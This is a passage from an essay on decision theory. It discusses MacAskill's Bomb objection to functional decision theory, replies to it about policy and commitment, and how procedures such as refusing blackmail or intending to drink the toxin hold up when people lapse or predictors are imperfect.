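Whether an act counts as right can matter more to a person who has to follow the procedure than to a program. MacAskill recommends *global* CDT, which judges acts, characters and rules alike by their expected effects. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He therefore dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality", because it is the disposition to cooperate that is rational and the act of cooperating that is irrational. But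 someone who believes this will think she is making a mistake each time she cooperates. She will always be tempted to stop, and an observer who knows her well may expect her to give in. A program that never checks whether its acts meet the criterion doesn't have this problem.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill's *Bomb* makes the temptation about as strong as it can be. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left, you will slowly burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise kept Left empty. Her error rate is 1 in a trillion trillion. In a note, she told you that she had predicted Right. You know that nobody will ever predict you again.

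Let L be the number of dollars you would pay to avoid burning to death.

| | Average cost before you see anything | Cost once you have seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | L ÷ 10²⁴ | L |
| Take Right | $100 | $100 |

Judged in advance, taking Left is the better policy unless L is more than $10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion dollars). Left can be the better policy even if the predictor is much less accurate. If L is $10 million, for example, she only has to err less than once in 100,000 cases.

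If you follow CDT or EDT, you see the bomb, take Right and lose $100, whereas if you follow FDT, you take Left and burn. MacAskill thinks taking Left violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his name for the basic constraint that if you are certain what situation you are in and what each option will bring, you should choose the option that brings the most. He considers FDT's advice here much less plausible than the worst advice of CDT or EDT. According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), much of the criticism of FDT concerns recommendations like this one.

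The advice follows only after a small change to the case. A commenter on MacAskill's article asked what the simulated you saw. If it saw an empty box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the box empty. If the predictor errs, you take Right, pay $100 and live. UDT then gives the common-sense answer. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* fixes this by having the predictor ask what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up.

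In reply to MacAskill, Demski argues from the problem's own probabilities that taking Left is the best policy. He thinks anyone who describes a decision problem should have in mind how agents come to face it, and should judge a policy by all the outcomes that process could produce. People who would take Left almost never see a bomb. He compares the objection to that of a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that the bet was a bad idea.

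However, the person looking at the bomb still has a decision to make, while the gambler does not. A closer comparison would be a gambler who sees that he has lost the roll but can still pay $100 to cancel the bet. Most people would cancel. Demski could answer that nobody would have offered such good odds to a gambler who was known to cancel. That is true, and it is a good reason to become someone who doesn't cancel, but the good odds no longer help him once the dice have landed.

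A participant in the 2019 exchange traced the conflict to what the agent cares about. Before looking, you care about every way things could go, including those in which Left is empty, but after looking you care only about the situation you are in. An agent that never updates still gives weight to the other possibilities. The participant admitted that people tend to change in this way and that it is unclear whether they should, which makes updateless reasoning less compelling for people.

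The commitment post describes taking Left more gently, as loyalty to one's past self, who would have made the commitment. Defenders of the act then needn't call it rational. The post's proposal is to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. In its example, someone who has made this commitment weeps in front of the bomb for a long time, then takes Left because doing anything else would be a betrayal. This makes the act easier to understand. But people usually forgive a broken promise when keeping it would have been fatal and helped nobody, and breaking a promise to one's past self seems no harder to forgive than breaking one to a friend.

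Real people can also doubt the set-up, which Bomb rules out by stipulation. Someone who is sure she would take Left, and then sees a bomb there, has far more reason to doubt the story about the predictor than to believe that it made an error with a probability of 1 in a trillion trillion. Suppose she thought beforehand that the story had a probability d of being false, and that if it was false, the bomb would be there half the time whatever she would do. With L at $10 million, a policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb has an expected cost of about d × $5 million. This exceeds the $100 price of taking Right once d is above 1 in 50,000. Few people should have less doubt than that about any story involving a dead predictor, so for most people the best policy in advance is also to take Right. The objection to FDT still applies for an ideal agent that is certain of the set-up.

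### How following a procedure fails in practice

Calculations of a procedure's value usually assume that the agent will follow it. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Suppose a sober evening at the bar is worth 10 to her, an evening at home 0 and a relapse −50. If she has an 80% chance of staying sober, going is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. She should go only if her chance of staying sober is above five in six. Someone choosing a procedure for herself should therefore account for the chance that she will lapse, and may do better with a less demanding rule that she can keep.

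How much harm a lapse does depends on what the blackmailer stands to gain or lose. In counterfactual blackmail, the researcher gains $100 million if the program pays and loses $150 million if it refuses. A researcher who cared only about average profit would release the virus only if the chance of payment was above 60%, so a program that gave in half the time would still be safe. But suppose a blackmailer demands $100 to keep an embarrassing secret, and making the threat costs him $1. He profits on average if his victim has more than a 1% chance of paying, so even occasional exceptions remove most of the protection against such cheap threats.

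Exceptions made under pressure are also easy to predict. If you refuse all blackmail except when the threatened loss is enormous, a blackmailer who knows this will threaten an enormous loss. You can check a proposed exception by asking whether you would have written it into the procedure at the start, knowing that others would read it. You would have included "unless the toxin turns out to be lethal", but not "unless I already have the money", because the cerebroscope would have detected that exception and you would not have been paid.

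Sometimes an agent will keep its commitment, but nobody can tell beforehand that it will. Wapner (2024) replaces the perfect cerebroscope with a lie detector and puts the accuracy of real ones at 70–80%, for both true and false statements. At 75%, someone who truly intends to drink, and does so whether or not she gets paid, can expect $6,500, which is $7,500 less $1,000 for the sickness. Someone who only claims to have the intention can expect $2,500, or $4,000 less. The advantage of really intending to drink disappears at 55% accuracy, and with a detector no better than chance, being resolute just costs $1,000. Similarly, Gauthier's farmer could be entirely willing to return a favour and still harvest alone if his neighbour couldn't distinguish him from farmers who would leave for Florida without returning it.

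An agent may also keep following a procedure after the correlation behind it has gone. If a coin-tossing machine has replaced the predictor in Newcomb's problem, Ana loses $1,000 every time she takes one box, and gains nothing. But she shouldn't give up one-boxing at the first doubt, because a chance of just over 1 in 800 that her procedure influenced a real predictor can be enough to justify it. In Spohn's version of the toxin puzzle, where the reward is only ten times as large as the harm from drinking the toxin, the chance that the cerebroscope works would have to be above 10%.

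It is easy to confuse a correlation that never existed with one that has already had its effect. At noon, you might learn that the $10,000 is in your account, or that the cerebroscope was broken and the scientist paid you on a coin toss. In both cases drinking will gain you nothing more. But you knew when you decided to drink that the money would come first, whereas you would never have decided to drink if you had known the machine was broken. You can safely include an exception for broken machines in your intention, because it loses you nothing when the machine works. However, someone holding a glass of toxin badly wants to believe that the machine was broken, so she should ask for the same evidence that would have convinced her the night before.
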